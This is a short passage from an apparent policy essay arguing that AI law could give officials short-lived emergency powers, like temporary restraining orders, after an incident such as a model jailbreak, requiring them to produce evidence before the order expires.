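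Under Anthropic's own threshold, officials would have had to explain how the Fable jailbreak could plausibly lead to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Given what experts thought of Mythos, they might have succeeded. But a full inquiry could easily have taken longer than the 18 days the order lasted, and an attacker would not have waited for it to finish. American courts handle a similar problem with temporary restraining orders. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge finds good cause to extend it. An AI law could give officials the same short-lived power and require them to produce their evidence before it expired.
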